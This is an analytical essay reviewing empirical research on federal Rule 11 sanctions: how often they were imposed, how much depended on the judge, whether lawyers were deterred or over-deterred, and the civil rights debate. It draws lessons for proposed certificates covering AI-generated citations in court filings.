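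The judges gave these numbers from memory, and privately thinking a paper is groundless is not the same as making a formal finding. Judges could also respond more mildly, and two-thirds said they had warned lawyers about Rule 11 in at least a few cases that year. In Arizona, 15 of the 124 rulings that refused sanctions came with a written warning. Still, the survey can only have understated the number of unpunished violations, because judges couldn't report those they hadn't noticed. A judge can detect a false statement about the law by looking it up, but nobody can see that a lawyer did no research for a statement that happens to be true.

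### What the penalties cost

The most common sanction was an order to pay some of the opponent's legal fees, which appeared in 169 of the 205 rulings. The median award was lowest in eastern Michigan, at $1,000, and highest in the District of Columbia, at $3,776. Individual awards ranged from $10 to $50,000, and only 29 exceeded $5,000. Eighteen rulings included a fine payable to the court, two required lawyers to take classes, and one led to a lawyer's suspension from practice.

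The fee awards with a stated amount total about $540,000, or roughly $10 for each case filed in the five districts, which is a tiny average cost for signing court papers. Careless lawyers faced a higher expected cost than this average, and the total leaves out damage to a lawyer's reputation.

At least eight of Arizona's sanctions imposed an unusual penalty on prisoners who had sued without a lawyer. Judges required these prisoners, who had already breached one certificate, to attach an additional certificate of compliance with Rule 11 to their future filings.

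### How much depended on the judge

A signer's risk of sanctions varied greatly with the judge. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of their Rule 11 rulings, another in 11 percent and a third in 57 percent. The number of requests for sanctions also varied, from eight to 32 per judge.

With so few rulings per judge, imposition rates would vary somewhat by chance alone. The Federal Judicial Center tested for this and found differences among judges that were too large to attribute to chance in Arizona, northern Georgia and eastern Michigan, but not in the District of Columbia or western Texas. The most obvious explanation is that some judges liked the rule more than others did. Lawyers may also have learned which judges were receptive and saved their motions for them, and judges who threw out weak cases early may have left opponents with little reason to pursue sanctions. The Center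 could not separate these explanations with its data.

The survey showed the same unevenness across the country. In the past year, 27 percent of judges had issued no sanctions, while about 7 percent had issued ten or more. Sixty-nine percent had imposed no sanction on their own initiative. In the recent cases over AI-generated citations, by contrast, judges have generally started the proceedings.

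Willging's interviews suggest that a few judges who sanctioned often could give a whole district its reputation for sanctions. He interviewed 17 judges in districts known for sanctions and 16 in districts that rarely used them. No judge in the second group reported more than five sanctions in the past year, and neither did 11 of the judges in the first group. The other six accounted for the difference between the groups. He had chosen the judges in the first group because they had written a sanctions order, so the typical judge in those districts probably imposed fewer sanctions than the judges he interviewed.

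Lawyers' experience of sanctions also varied by location. In the spring of 1991, Kritzer and Zemans surveyed lawyers who practiced in 11 federal districts, and nearly three-quarters of the 4,496 they contacted replied. Among those who worked mainly in one of the 11 districts, 7.7 percent had been counsel in a case that led to Rule 11 sanctions in the previous 12 months. The share ranged from 3.7 percent in Montana to 11.5 percent in northern Illinois. Much of the variation was associated with big cities, and the two researchers could explain it without assuming special local customs.

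The survey's figure of one lawyer in 13 is much higher than the sanction rate of one case in 270 because a lawyer may handle many cases in a year, and the survey counted everyone involved in a sanctioned case, including the lawyers on the winning side. It measures how often lawyers were involved in a case where someone was penalized, which was much more often than they were penalized themselves.

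### Ten cases, 292 judges

In 1985, Kassin gave many judges the same facts, so differences between their answers could not be due to differences between their cases, as they might be in the case files. He summarized ten real disputes from published opinions, each in two to four pages that ended with a request for Rule 11 sanctions. He sent each of 474 active federal trial judges one randomly chosen summary, never of a case from the judge's own district. The 292 who replied said whether the rule had been broken, whether the violation was willful and whether they would award legal fees.

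Overall, 48 percent would have awarded fees. The share ranged from 11 percent for a racketeering claim against a broadcaster to 86 percent for a trademark case. Differences in the quality of the filings could explain that range, but judges also disagreed about the same filing. In one summary, a deputy sheriff had sued because he lost his job without a hearing. Of the 32 judges who read it, 12 saw a willful violation, nine saw a violation that was not willful, and 11 saw no violation.

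Kassin also asked the judges about the lawyer's state of mind, so he could separate carelessness from bad faith. Of the judges who ruled on fees, 175 believed that the lawyer had acted in good faith but had not made an adequate inquiry. The 1983 wording made this a violation and required a sanction. Yet 91 of the 175 refused to award fees, and only nine of those 91 chose another penalty, so 47 percent of the 175 would have imposed no sanction at all. Among judges who thought the lawyer had acted in bad faith, 91 percent awarded fees.

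The experiment was run less than two years after the revision, and some judges may not have absorbed the new standard. It is also easier to award fees in a case summary than to punish a real lawyer who will soon be back in court. But the answers matched the judges' real behavior fairly well. Among judges who had imposed at least two Rule 11 sanctions in the past year, 58 percent awarded fees in Kassin's case, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

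Fee awards also varied with what the judge thought sanctions were for. Judges who mainly wanted to compensate the opponent awarded fees 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who stressed deterrence and 35 percent for those who stressed punishment. This makes sense, because the opponent has spent the money whether or not the signer deserves blame. Whether a careless signer had to pay fees therefore depended partly on a question of principle on which judges disagreed.

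Judges also could not easily have corrected for this by following their colleagues. They were asked what percentage of the other judges in their district would award fees in the same case. The average guess was 38 percent overall, 63 percent among judges who awarded fees themselves, and 14 percent among those who refused.

### After 1993

Nobody appears to have repeated the Center's file-by-file count for the years after the 1993 revision, so there is no later rate to compare with one in 270. The committee designed the revision, with its discretionary sanctions and safe harbor, to reduce the number of Rule 11 motions, so the rates from the late 1980s are more likely to be a high point than typical.

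A new count would also be harder to interpret. If a signer withdraws a paper during the safe harbor, the docket may show the withdrawal but not the threat of sanctions that caused it. Fewer recorded sanctions could mean that opponents had stopped complaining, or that their complaints were leading signers to withdraw papers.

### Did mandatory wording produce enforcement?

The surge after 1983 does not by itself show that compulsory sanctions work, because the revision also made other changes. It replaced the test of the signer's good faith with an objective standard, and it expressly allowed judges to make the violator pay the opponent's legal fees. Since opponents started nearly all the proceedings, the prospect of recovering fees may have mattered more than the requirement that judges impose sanctions.

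The mandatory wording led some judges to sanction more often. One of them told the Center, "The court of appeals has mandated or I would rarely impose sanctions." Others avoided the duty by not finding a violation, since a judge had to impose a sanction only after finding one. Kassin's results reflect worse on the mandatory wording, because nearly half of his judges imposed no sanction even after identifying the inadequate inquiry themselves.

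The 1983 amendments that toughened Rule 11 also introduced Rule 26(g), a similar certificate for discovery papers. A lawyer who signs a discovery request, response or objection certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. A judge who finds an unjustified violation must still impose a sanction, although sanctions under Rule 11 became discretionary in 1993.

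Twenty-five years later, in *Mancia v. Mayflower Textile Services* (2008), the federal magistrate judge Paul Grimm called Rule 26(g) one of the most important discovery rules but "apparently least understood or followed." Workers had sued for unpaid wages, and the defendants had answered their requests for information with stock objections that gave no particulars. Grimm reasoned that the defendants either had no factual basis for the objections, which would violate the rule, or had made an inquiry and failed to say what it showed, which would waive their right to object. He fined no one and told the lawyers to meet and work out what discovery the case justified.

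Grimm later argued, with Grossman and Brown, that AI certificates merely repeat existing duties. *Mancia* complicates both sides' arguments in that debate. It shows that lawyers widely ignored a duty to inquire, but that duty already came with a signed certificate and a compulsory penalty.

The neglect probably has practical causes. A lawyer who receives an evasive answer in discovery usually wants the documents. The lawyer can ask the judge to order their production under a different rule, which also shifts legal fees and doesn't require proof that the other lawyer failed to inquire. When both sides use stock objections, neither has much reason to draw attention to them.

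In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress tried to enforce Rule 11 without relying on opponents to report violations. When a private securities lawsuit reaches final adjudication, the judge must put on record whether each party and each lawyer complied with Rule 11 in the complaint, the responses to it and the motions that could have decided the case. If the judge finds a violation, the judge must impose a sanction, which the law presumes will be an award of the opponent's legal fees. Congress thus restored mandatory sanctions for these cases just over two years after the revised Rule 11 took effect.

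In *Judicial Noncompliance with Mandatory Procedural Rules under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, Henderson and Hubbard (2015) examined whether judges carried out the review and found that they regularly left out the findings. Judges face no penalty for leaving them out, and by the end of a case the parties seldom have anything to gain by insisting on them.

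## Did the threat of sanctions make lawyers check more?

A sanction in one case out of 270 may or may not have made the lawyers in the other 269 cases more careful. Nobody seems to have tested this by recording how long lawyers spent on research before and after the 1983 revision. Researchers instead asked lawyers whether the rule had changed their habits, and asked judges whether filings had improved.

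### Two courts in one city

The most useful comparison comes from Spokane, Washington, where the federal and state courts had almost the same rule but enforced it very differently. In 1985, Washington State adopted a near copy of the 1983 version of federal Rule 11, including the compulsory sanctions. Hess (1992), in *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court*, searched the case files of both courts and surveyed the city's judges and lawyers in 1990. He wrote to all 1,095 lawyers with an office or home in the county, and 506 replied. Of these, 41 did at least three-quarters of their civil litigation in federal court, and 247 did at least that share in the state courts.

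| | Federal court | State court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for sanctions in 1990 | 31 | 48 |
| Requests that led to a sanction | 9 (29%) | 4 (8%) |
| Lawyers who practiced mainly in this court | 41 | 247 |
| Said the rule had increased their inquiry into facts | 71% | 49% |
| Said the rule had increased their inquiry into the law | 63% | 45% |
| Had warned an opponent about Rule 11 | 51% | 46% |
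| Thought the rule had reduced frivolous suits, defenses or motions | 38% | 49% |

The percentages understate the gap in enforcement because the state court was much busier. The federal court issued one sanction for every 79 civil cases filed that year, and the state court issued one for every 1,048. More of the federal practitioners also reported extra checking, but this doesn't prove that enforcement caused it.

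The federal group is small, however. Its 71 percent represents 29 lawyers, and if five of them had answered differently, the figure would have been 59 percent. By the usual statistical formula, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 37 points for factual inquiry and from 2 to 34 points for legal inquiry. So federal practitioners were probably more likely to report extra checking, but the survey is too small to establish by how much.

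Even if the difference between the courts is real, the threat of sanctions may not have caused it. Nearly half of the federal court's sanctions since 1983 came in 1990, the year of the survey. From 1984 to 1989, its judges granted only 10 of 79 requests, or 13 percent, so the court had been much less strict for most of the period the lawyers were describing. Hess also told lawyers to treat the federal and state rules as one when they gave their opinions, so a lawyer with mostly state cases may have been thinking of the few federal ones. Fewer than a third of government lawyers reported more inquiry, compared with over half of those in large firms, and Hess did not adjust the comparison between the courts for kind of practice.

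Fear of the judge is a weaker explanation for the state lawyers' answers. Many knew a sanction was unlikely, and one wrote that the court would "never do anything about it." Yet nearly half said the rule had made them look into the facts more. They may have wanted to avoid accusations from opponents, since lawyers warned each other about Rule 11 almost as often in state court as in federal court. Or the rule may have reminded them of a duty, as supporters of AI certificates hope a signature will.

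All these answers are self-reports, and lawyers could flatter themselves by claiming to have improved or by implying that their opponents had more need to. In the federal court in Spokane, Washington, 71 percent said they had increased their own fact inquiry, but only 40 percent had noticed an increase among their opponents. Hess compares this with an earlier survey in northern California, where 46 percent reported an increase in their own inquiry and 59 percent saw one in their opponents'. Lawyers who answered "no effect" may have always checked their facts, or may still not check them. A reported increase could mean anything from one more phone call a month to ten more hours on every complaint.

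Another of Hess's comparisons suggests that the frequency of requests for sanctions may have mattered more than the chance that a judge would grant them. Federal judges in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, granted 19 percent of requests, about the same as the 17 percent in Spokane's federal court from 1984 to 1990. But only 44 percent of Third Circuit lawyers said that the rule had increased their fact inquiry. Requests were about twice as common in the Spokane court, relative to its caseload. Lawyers there also answered two or three years later, when they had more experience with the rule, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more frequent requests from the effect of experience.

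### Changes without a threat

Kritzer and Zemans's much larger survey, which found that 7.7 percent of lawyers had been counsel in a sanctioned case within a year, asked about specific events instead of general impressions. They ran it for the American Judicature Society, a court-reform organization, and took the names of lead lawyers from a sample of dockets, leaving out lawyers for the federal government. They sent each lawyer a 12-page questionnaire up to three times, with a letter from the chief judge of the circuit. Of the 3,358 lawyers who replied, the published comparison of districts uses the 2,421 who worked mainly in one of the 11 districts surveyed.

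Lawyers were asked whether, in the past 12 months, concern about sanctions had led them to do something or consciously decide against something in a case where neither the judge nor the opponent had mentioned Rule 11. In the published group, 29.7 percent said yes, nearly four times the share who had been in a sanctioned case. This is the best evidence that the rule affected lawyers well beyond the few cases with penalties.

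But a change of conduct did not have to be a check. The questionnaire gave these examples:

- leaving out or modifying a claim or defense
- deciding not to file a document
- choosing state court over federal court, or trying to move a case from state to federal court
- doing additional investigation or research

Only the last of these is plainly checking. A lawyer who dropped a claim may have investigated it and found it weak, or dropped it out of caution without investigating. A lawyer who went to state court to avoid the federal rule may have checked nothing at all. The 29.7 percent combines all of these, so the share who did more research could be much smaller. It also counts a lawyer who did one of these things once in the year the same as one who did them in every case. On the other hand, the question would have missed people who now checked routinely and no longer thought about Rule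 11 when they did.

Lawyers tended to be more likely to say they had changed their conduct in districts where sanctions were more common. In the three big-city districts, 10.0 percent had been in a sanctioned case and 36.8 percent had changed their conduct without a threat of sanctions. In the three least urban districts, the figures were 6.2 and 23.3 percent. Across all 11 districts, the correlation between the two percentages was about 0.6, though western Wisconsin had slightly more sanctions than average and the smallest share of lawyers who changed their conduct.

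This may not show that sanctions make lawyers careful, because lawyers who spend more of their time in federal court have more chances both to see a sanction and to worry about one. Kritzer and Zemans found that the share of a lawyer's practice spent in federal court was the strongest and most consistent predictor of experience with the rule. After they adjusted for that share, the lawyer's type of work, the circuit and the size of the local cities, individual districts no longer differed in unprompted changes by more than chance would produce.

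The threat of sanctions seems to have come mostly from other lawyers, often in an opponent's letter or phone call. About a third of the lawyers surveyed (34.3 percent) had been in a case where one side raised a possible violation with the other outside court and took it no further.

### Did filings improve?

Extra checking should have led to fewer groundless filings, unless lawyers checked the wrong things or filed anyway. In Spokane, three of the six federal judges and seven of the nine state judges who replied thought that Rule 11 had reduced the number of frivolous suits, defenses and motions. So did 38 percent of the federal practitioners and 49 percent of the state practitioners. Federal lawyers, whose court was stricter, reported more checking than state lawyers but were less likely to report a drop in frivolous filings. With only 41 federal lawyers, that 11-point difference could easily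 be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that stricter enforcement improved filings, and Hess concluded that his data did not support the case for more of it.

Judges across the country were also divided. In 1990 the Federal Judicial Center asked them whether the problem of groundless litigation had changed in their districts since the 1983 revision. Of the 455 who answered, 41 percent said it had got better, 43 percent said it had stayed the same and 8 percent said it had got worse. The rest said there had never been a problem. Most of the judges who noticed a change saw an improvement, but they were relying on their memory of seven years earlier, and other developments could have contributed.

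The Center also asked judges how well the rule deterred particular kinds of groundless filing. For false or unsupported facts in a complaint, 12 percent called it very effective, 41 percent moderately effective and 30 percent slightly effective. They thought it worked less well against groundless denials in a defendant's answer, where 29 percent called it ineffective. This fits the pattern of enforcement, because opponents challenged complaints far more often than answers. But Hess's survey found little difference between the two sides in Spokane. About half of the plaintiffs' lawyers and half of the defendants' lawyers there said they had increased their inquiries, even though 17 of the federal court's 19 sanctions had gone against the plaintiff's side.

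Judges rated Rule 11 sanctions less effective than several of their other tools for managing groundless litigation. Twenty-three percent rated sanctions very effective, compared with 31 percent for informal admonitions, 40 percent for conferences to narrow the issues, and 51 percent each for prompt rulings on motions to dismiss and on motions for summary judgment, which can end a case without a trial.

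These ratings are better evidence of how well the tools dispose of bad claims than of whether they make lawyers check more. Quickly dismissing a bad claim deals with it very effectively, whether or not the lawyer did any research. The prospect of a quick dismissal may discourage careless filing, but the judges weren't asked about that separately. The Center also suggested that judges gave sanctions a low rating because they used them much less often than the other tools and so had less opportunity to see them work.

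Burbank (1989), in *The Transformation of American Civil Procedure*, warned against treating every change in lawyers' practice as an improvement. Even additional legal research before filing may at some point cost more than it is worth, he wrote, particularly since so many cases settle. Suppose lawyers spend five extra hours on each complaint and find one groundless claim in every 40 complaints. Their clients then pay for 200 hours of work to prevent one bad filing, and much of that research goes unused in the cases that settle early.

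How far this applies to AI certificates depends on what they require. Confirming that a cited decision exists takes a few minutes, and a fake one can waste hours of the opponent's and the judge's time. Burbank's warning therefore has little force against requiring that check, but more against a duty to verify every sentence that an AI system helped to write, including those that nobody will ever dispute.

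### What happened after 1993

In December 1993 the rulemakers softened the rule by making sanctions discretionary and adding the safe harbor. If the tougher version had been deterring groundless filings, their number should have risen afterwards.

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges on this question twice. For *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, Shapard, Cort and colleagues (1995) sent questionnaires to 148 judges who had served under the old version of Rule 11 and to more than a thousand federal trial lawyers. For *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*, Rauma and Willging (2005) wrote to 400 judges, half of them appointed before 1992, and 278 replied. Of those who replied, 7 percent said the problem had grown, 54 percent said it was the same and 19 percent said it had shrunk. But the later appointees were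 comparing the present with their first year on the bench, so only the answers from the 128 longer-serving judges are relevant to the effect of the 1993 change.

| Judges' view of groundless litigation | 1990 survey: since the 1983 revision | 1995 survey: since the 1993 revision | 2005 survey: since the 1993 revision, judges appointed before 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger problem | 8% | 9% | 7% |
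| Same | 43% | 68% | 48% |
| Smaller problem | 41% | 14% | 25% |
| Never a problem | 8% | 3% | 9% |
| Could not say | Left out of the percentages | 6% | 11% |

In both later surveys, more judges thought the problem had shrunk than thought it had grown. Judges may not have noticed papers withdrawn during the safe harbor, but defendants' lawyers would have seen them, because they receive the groundless complaints. In 1995, 10 percent of defendants' lawyers said the problem had grown and 12 percent said it had shrunk.

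Judges' ratings of the problem at the time of each survey are less reassuring. In 1990 about a quarter of judges called it moderate or worse, according to the Federal Judicial Center's final report. The figure was 40 percent in 1995 and 15 percent in 2005. The increase in 1995 is too large to dismiss as chance, and it came soon after the rule was softened. However, the 1990 question was about the judge's district, while the 1995 question was about the judge's own docket. The 1995 sample also left out recent appointees, who in 2005 were less likely than longer-serving judges to see a problem. Most of the judges who called the problem moderate or large in 1995 also said it had not changed, so differences between the surveys probably explain much of the increase.

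All three surveys measure what judges noticed or remembered, not how much lawyers checked. Judges' approval of the rule is even weaker evidence, because they tended to approve of whichever version was in force. In 1990, 80 percent wanted to keep the 1983 wording. In 2005, 87 percent preferred the 1993 wording, and only 5 percent wanted to return to the 1983 wording.

### Why softer sanctions may have made little difference

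One explanation is that sanctions never mattered much, and that lawyers who check do so for other reasons, such as professional pride or fear of losing the case. Sanctions were rare even when the rule made them compulsory, and Spokane's state lawyers reported more checking in a court that hardly ever imposed them. But this doesn't explain why many judges saw an improvement after 1983, or why almost a third of the lawyers in the Judicature Society's survey could recall changing something within the past year specifically because of possible sanctions.

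Alternatively, lawyers may have kept habits they learned during the strict decade. One judge told the Federal Judicial Center in 1990 that the amended rule had set a new standard of professional responsibility and that lawyers were generally conforming to it. Such habits should fade as new lawyers replace those who learned them under the threat of compulsory sanctions. Yet by 2005, some lawyers had practiced for 11 years without working under the strict version, and judges still saw no general decline. This explanation holds only if older lawyers passed their habits on, or if law schools and firms kept teaching the duty after the penalty weakened.

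It is also possible that the remaining threat was enough, since judges could still punish a careless signer after 1993. A warning may work without any penalty. Spokane's federal judges believed that 59 of the 64 warnings they had given lawyers about Rule 11 had been effective, and its state judges said the same of 19 out of 24. One judge in the 1990 survey wrote, "I have found the rule most useful as a threat," and had seldom needed to impose sanctions as a result. Shapard and colleagues found that most judges in 1995 thought groundless litigation was at most a small problem, but only 4 percent thought Rule 11 was unnecessary. This suggested to them that the rule was keeping the problem small.

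The 1993 revision also changed the rule more than it changed what judges did. Kassin's experiment suggests that judges had often withheld the compulsory penalty from careless lawyers who acted in good faith, and the revision only permitted this. The revision is therefore decent evidence that courts can do without compulsory sanctions, but poor evidence that they can do without sanctions altogether.

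The idea that a modest threat is enough fits the surveys best, partly because it would fit almost any result short of a sharp rise in bad filings. A stronger test would compare courts that had adopted the tougher rule with courts that never had. Such a comparison was possible in 1992, when, by Hess's count, 34 states substantially followed the 1983 version of Rule 11 and 16 still had rules modeled on the older one. Hess knew of no empirical study of the rule in any state court except his own.

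## What did the threat of sanctions deter that it should not have?

The rulemakers wanted Rule 11 to stop groundless filings. The threat of sanctions can over-deter by also making people give up things the rule allows, such as a doubtful but arguable claim or an argument that the law should change. The drafters saw this danger and told judges in their 1983 note that the rule was "not intended to chill an attorney's enthusiasm or creativity" (quoted in Tobias, 1992, *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11*).

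Over-deterrence is hard to observe because a case a lawyer turns away leaves no court record. No judge rules on it, so nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. The client may find another lawyer, sue without one or give up, and the first lawyer may never find out which.

Even the public withdrawal of a claim is hard to interpret. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) reports on a Colorado lawsuit, *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, in which a magistrate judge warned the plaintiff that suing a dozen board members and officers of a non-profit without a plausible basis for holding them personally liable could lead to sanctions. If a plaintiff drops such defendants after a warning, the docket doesn't show whether the warning removed groundless claims or deterred valid ones.

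### Cases that lawyers turned away

Researchers therefore had to ask lawyers what they had not filed. In Kritzer and Zemans's survey, 18.3 percent of the 2,421 lawyers said that in the past 12 months, primarily because of Rule 11, they had done at least one of these things:

- advised a client not to pursue a lawsuit that the lawyer thought had some merit
- advised a client to settle in order to avoid a suit that would be difficult to defend
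- declined to represent a paying client
- declined to represent a client for free

Only the first item mentions merit. Some settlements may have been sensible, and a lawyer who turns away a client with a hopeless claim is doing what the rule's drafters hoped for. The share of lawyers who gave up a case with some merit may therefore be well below 18.3 percent. But the question did not cover good claims that lawyers left out of lawsuits they did file.

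Hess asked Spokane lawyers more directly about merit. Among those who practiced mainly in federal court, 15 percent said that fear of sanctions had stopped them from accepting a meritorious case, and 23 percent said it had stopped them from asserting a meritorious claim or defense. Among those who practiced mainly in state court, the figures were 10 and 14 percent. *Iqbal's Retro Revolution* (Cooper, 2011) cites a 1988 study in which 20 percent of lawyers had held back an arguably meritorious case. These lawyers were judging the merit of their own cases, and some probably judged generously. Still, the surveys are consistent enough to suggest that a substantial minority of lawyers believed they had given up legitimate cases, claims or defenses.

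Spokane's state court imposed only four sanctions in 1990, but about 25 of the lawyers who mainly practiced there said they had turned down a good case for fear of being sanctioned. Some may have been remembering earlier years or cases meant for federal court, but their fear still seems out of proportion to the risk.

Kritzer and Zemans's figures show a similar mismatch. Lawyers in districts with more sanctions were more likely to say they had changed their conduct in some way, but hardly more likely to have turned cases away. Across the 11 districts, the correlation between the share of lawyers who had been in a sanctioned case and the share who had turned a case away was only about 0.1. In northern Mississippi, where an average share had been in a sanctioned case, 29.2 percent had turned one away. In central California, which includes Los Angeles, sanctions were more common, but only 13.3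 percent had turned a case away. Eleven districts are too few to rule out a connection, but local enforcement does not explain much of the difference in how many lawyers turned cases away.

The type of practice explains more. Lawyers who worked alone or in firms of up to three were more likely to turn cases away than lawyers in mid-sized firms, and defense lawyers were less likely to do so than lawyers who represented both sides. Lawyers who represented civil rights plaintiffs stood out most. After adjustment for the other differences in the survey, their odds of having turned a case away were roughly three times those of plaintiffs' lawyers without a specialty.

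### The civil rights dispute

Critics of the 1983 rule thought it put civil rights plaintiffs, who sue over such things as racial discrimination or unlawful treatment by the police, at a particular disadvantage. These plaintiffs' lawyers often need to argue for a change in the law. They may also need evidence that only the defendant has. Cooper quotes a federal appeals judge, George Pratt, who called this a "Catch 22": "no information until litigation, but no litigation without information." Even a conscientious lawyer in that position can't finish the factual inquiry before filing. Tobias adds that many civil rights plaintiffs and their lawyers have little money, so even a small chance of a large penalty may deter them.

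Georgene Vairo counted 191 reported Rule 11 decisions in civil rights cases between August 1983 and December 1987. Tobias wrote that judges had sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs more than any other kind of civil litigant, and that in many districts these plaintiffs were nearly three times as likely to be sanctioned. Melissa Nelken surveyed judges and lawyers in northern California and found that the rule discouraged lawyers in many kinds of practice, not just civil rights, from seeking changes in the law.

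The Federal Judicial Center's study of five districts seems to contradict the critics on sanctions. It found that judges were less likely to grant sanctions requests against civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, or against those lawyers, than requests against anyone else.

| District | Contract cases with Rule 11 activity (projected) | Civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity (projected) | Imposition rate: civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, and their lawyers | Imposition rate: everyone else |
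| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | 3.4% | 6.9% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 3.5% | 3.6% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 2.6% | 5.6% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 2.4% | 6.3% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 3.4% | 6.7% | 23% | 33% |

Both sides' figures can be right because they measure different things. The critics were interested in how often a civil rights case led to a sanction, whereas the imposition rate measures how often judges granted requests for sanctions. In eastern Michigan, Rule 11 came up in about 6.3 percent of civil rights cases, and judges imposed sanctions in 41 percent of their rulings in such cases, whoever the target was. If each of those cases had produced one ruling, that would be 2.6 sanctions per 100 civil rights cases, compared with 0.9 per 100 contract cases. By this estimate, a civil rights case was almost three times as likely as a contract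 case to lead to a sanction, although judges treated the individual requests in much the same way.

However, of the 57 rulings that imposed sanctions in civil rights cases across the five districts, 31 were against defendants or against plaintiffs without lawyers. That weakens the claim that judges were punishing civil rights lawyers for creative advocacy, though some of the sanctions still fell on people who had sued on their own.

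Thomas Willging, one of the study's three authors, then read the file of every civil rights case in which a judge had imposed a sanction. He found no sanction for a good-faith argument to change the law. The sanctioned lawyers had not presented their arguments as attempts to change the law, and they tended to ignore unfavorable precedents or be unaware of them.

He found the argument of a subcontractor in Georgia among the more persuasive. A general contractor had rejected the company's bid for a role reserved for minority-owned businesses, then hired it for ordinary work at $208,000 less. The contractor later needed a minority subcontractor after all and pressed the company to submit papers as one. The company sued for the difference, claiming a civil rights violation, although its own president testified that the contractor had acted for purely economic reasons. The judge ordered $15,000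 in sanctions. The lawyers had a real grievance, but the judge said they had not investigated the facts behind the claim and had no good-faith argument for extending the law that far.

Willging was only one reader, and he was judging the arguments after a judge had rejected them. Even if he was right about every file, the threat of sanctions may still have deterred lawyers from making other arguments, because his method could only find arguments that had been made. If nervous lawyers had stopped filing their most adventurous cases, the remaining cases would have been safer, and judges would have had fewer reasons to impose sanctions. A low imposition rate is therefore consistent with either a harmless rule or a very intimidating one.

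Lawyers react to what they hear about sanctions, and the published opinions made sanctions look more likely than they were. A lawyer with a small practice might also fear a request for sanctions, because answering it takes unpaid hours even if the judge denies it. Civil rights lawyers faced more of these requests per case than most other lawyers did. One Arizona judge canceled a sanction against a civil rights plaintiff's lawyer to avoid a chilling effect, although the client still had to pay.

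Only 5 percent of the 503 judges who answered the Center's question thought the rule had impeded the development of the law. This is weak evidence on lawyers' fears, because judges don't see the cases that lawyers turn away. The Center's researchers recognized that lawyers might disagree and expected Kritzer and Zemans's survey to provide important information. Tobias (1994), in *Some Realism About Empiricism*, criticized some of that project's claims about its data but called the project the most comprehensive study of Rule 11 ever performed.

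The survey supports the critics' claim that fear of sanctions deterred civil rights cases. Lawyers for civil rights plaintiffs turned cases away unusually often, even though the Center had found that judges did not single them out for sanctions. In Spokane, a quarter of the lawyers who practiced mainly in federal court told Hess that the rule had made them less willing to assert civil rights claims, compared with 11 percent of those who practiced mainly in state court. Opposing parties in that federal court had directed 20 percent of their sanctions requests at civil rights cases brought by non-prisoners, which made up only 5 percent of the caseload. The judges granted those requests at about the usual rate.

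The rule probably discouraged some civil rights lawyers, mostly through the threat of requests for sanctions and the stories about them, rather than through judges' bias against their arguments. It is unknown how many good cases lawyers turned away as a result, but some of the cases they turned away must have been weak.

Environmental lawsuits are a useful comparison because, like civil rights suits, they often seek to develop the law. Tobias found only 14 published Rule 11 opinions in environmental cases, against an estimated 500 in civil rights cases, and concluded that the rule had not deterred people from bringing environmental suits. His category included suits by the government and by organizations such as the Sierra Club. Some of these plaintiffs had the resources to risk sanctions, which may partly explain why they were not deterred, but they also faced much less Rule 11 activity.

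When the Advisory Committee sent its proposed revision forward in 1991, it called the complaints "frequently exaggerated" but "not without some merit." It agreed that the rule had occasionally caused problems for people whose arguments were novel or whose evidence was in someone else's hands. The 1993 version addresses the second problem by letting signers flag claims that still need investigation. According to Cooper, the chilling effect then diminished by most accounts.

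### Costs for people already in court

The rule also gave lawyers a new way to attack opponents. Ninety-five percent of judges told the Federal Judicial Center in 1990 that at least some requests for Rule 11 sanctions were themselves groundless, and 31 percent said many or most were. In Hess's survey, 63 percent of federal practitioners and 49 percent of state practitioners agreed that lawyers used the rule to harass and intimidate opponents. The motions that Spokane's federal lawyers most often challenged under Rule 11 were themselves motions for sanctions.

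Each request could start satellite litigation, with its own briefs, sworn statements and hearing. Hess worked out what this meant for a typical judge in Spokane in 1990:

| Per judge, 1990 | Federal court | State court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for sanctions | 9 | 5 |
| Briefs | 15 | 6 |
| Sworn statements | 7 | 3 |
| Hearings | 5 | 3 |

Most of this work went into requests that failed. But the burden on judges was lighter than the number of documents suggests. The briefs devoted only three or four pages to Rule 11, and judges usually combined the hearing with one on another matter. In the Center's five districts, written opinions averaged between 1.2 and 2.5 pages on the rule. Cooper describes the courts as inundated with satellite litigation, which is hard to reconcile with a study that found Rule 11 activity in only 2 or 3 percent of cases. Of the judges who weighed the rule's benefits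 against the time they spent on it, 72 percent thought it was worth the time. The parties, who had to pay lawyers to write the briefs, might have answered differently, but the Center did not ask them in its study.

Hostility between lawyers was a more common complaint. Half of the judges (50.3 percent) said that a request for sanctions usually made opposing lawyers more contentious, while 7.9 percent said it usually calmed them. When Kritzer and Zemans asked lawyers an open question about the rule's biggest impact, 21.7 percent of the plaintiffs' lawyers who answered said that civility had decreased and 7.4 percent said it had increased. Among defense lawyers, about 15 percent gave each answer. One Spokane lawyer told Hess that an opponent who kept citing Rule 11 could expect no accommodation and would get everything in writing.

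The effect on settlement was smaller. According to the Federal Judicial Center's erratum, 20.3 percent of judges thought a request for sanctions usually impeded settlement. Another 11.0 percent thought a request usually encouraged settlement, 31.7 percent thought it could do either, and 37.1 percent saw no effect. The Center had first reported the 20.3 percent figure as 50.3 percent because of a printing error that repeated the percentages from the question about hostility.

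Some friction between lawyers and clients may have been a sign that the rule was working. About a third of Spokane's federal practitioners said the rule had strained their relations with clients. One lawyer said the hardest part was telling clients "that you need independent proof of their claims or positions." This was unpleasant for the client, but a lawyer who asks for proof before filing is making the inquiry that lawyers certify when they sign.

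### What could AI certificates deter?

An AI certificate could also discourage legitimate behavior, especially if the signer's promise is vague. A lawyer with a novel legal argument can't be sure beforehand whether a judge will call it frivolous, and the judges in Kassin's study disagreed even about identical filings. It is much easier to find out whether a cited decision exists. A certificate that covers only the existence of citations should therefore deter few careful people, because looking up every case before signing removes nearly all the risk.

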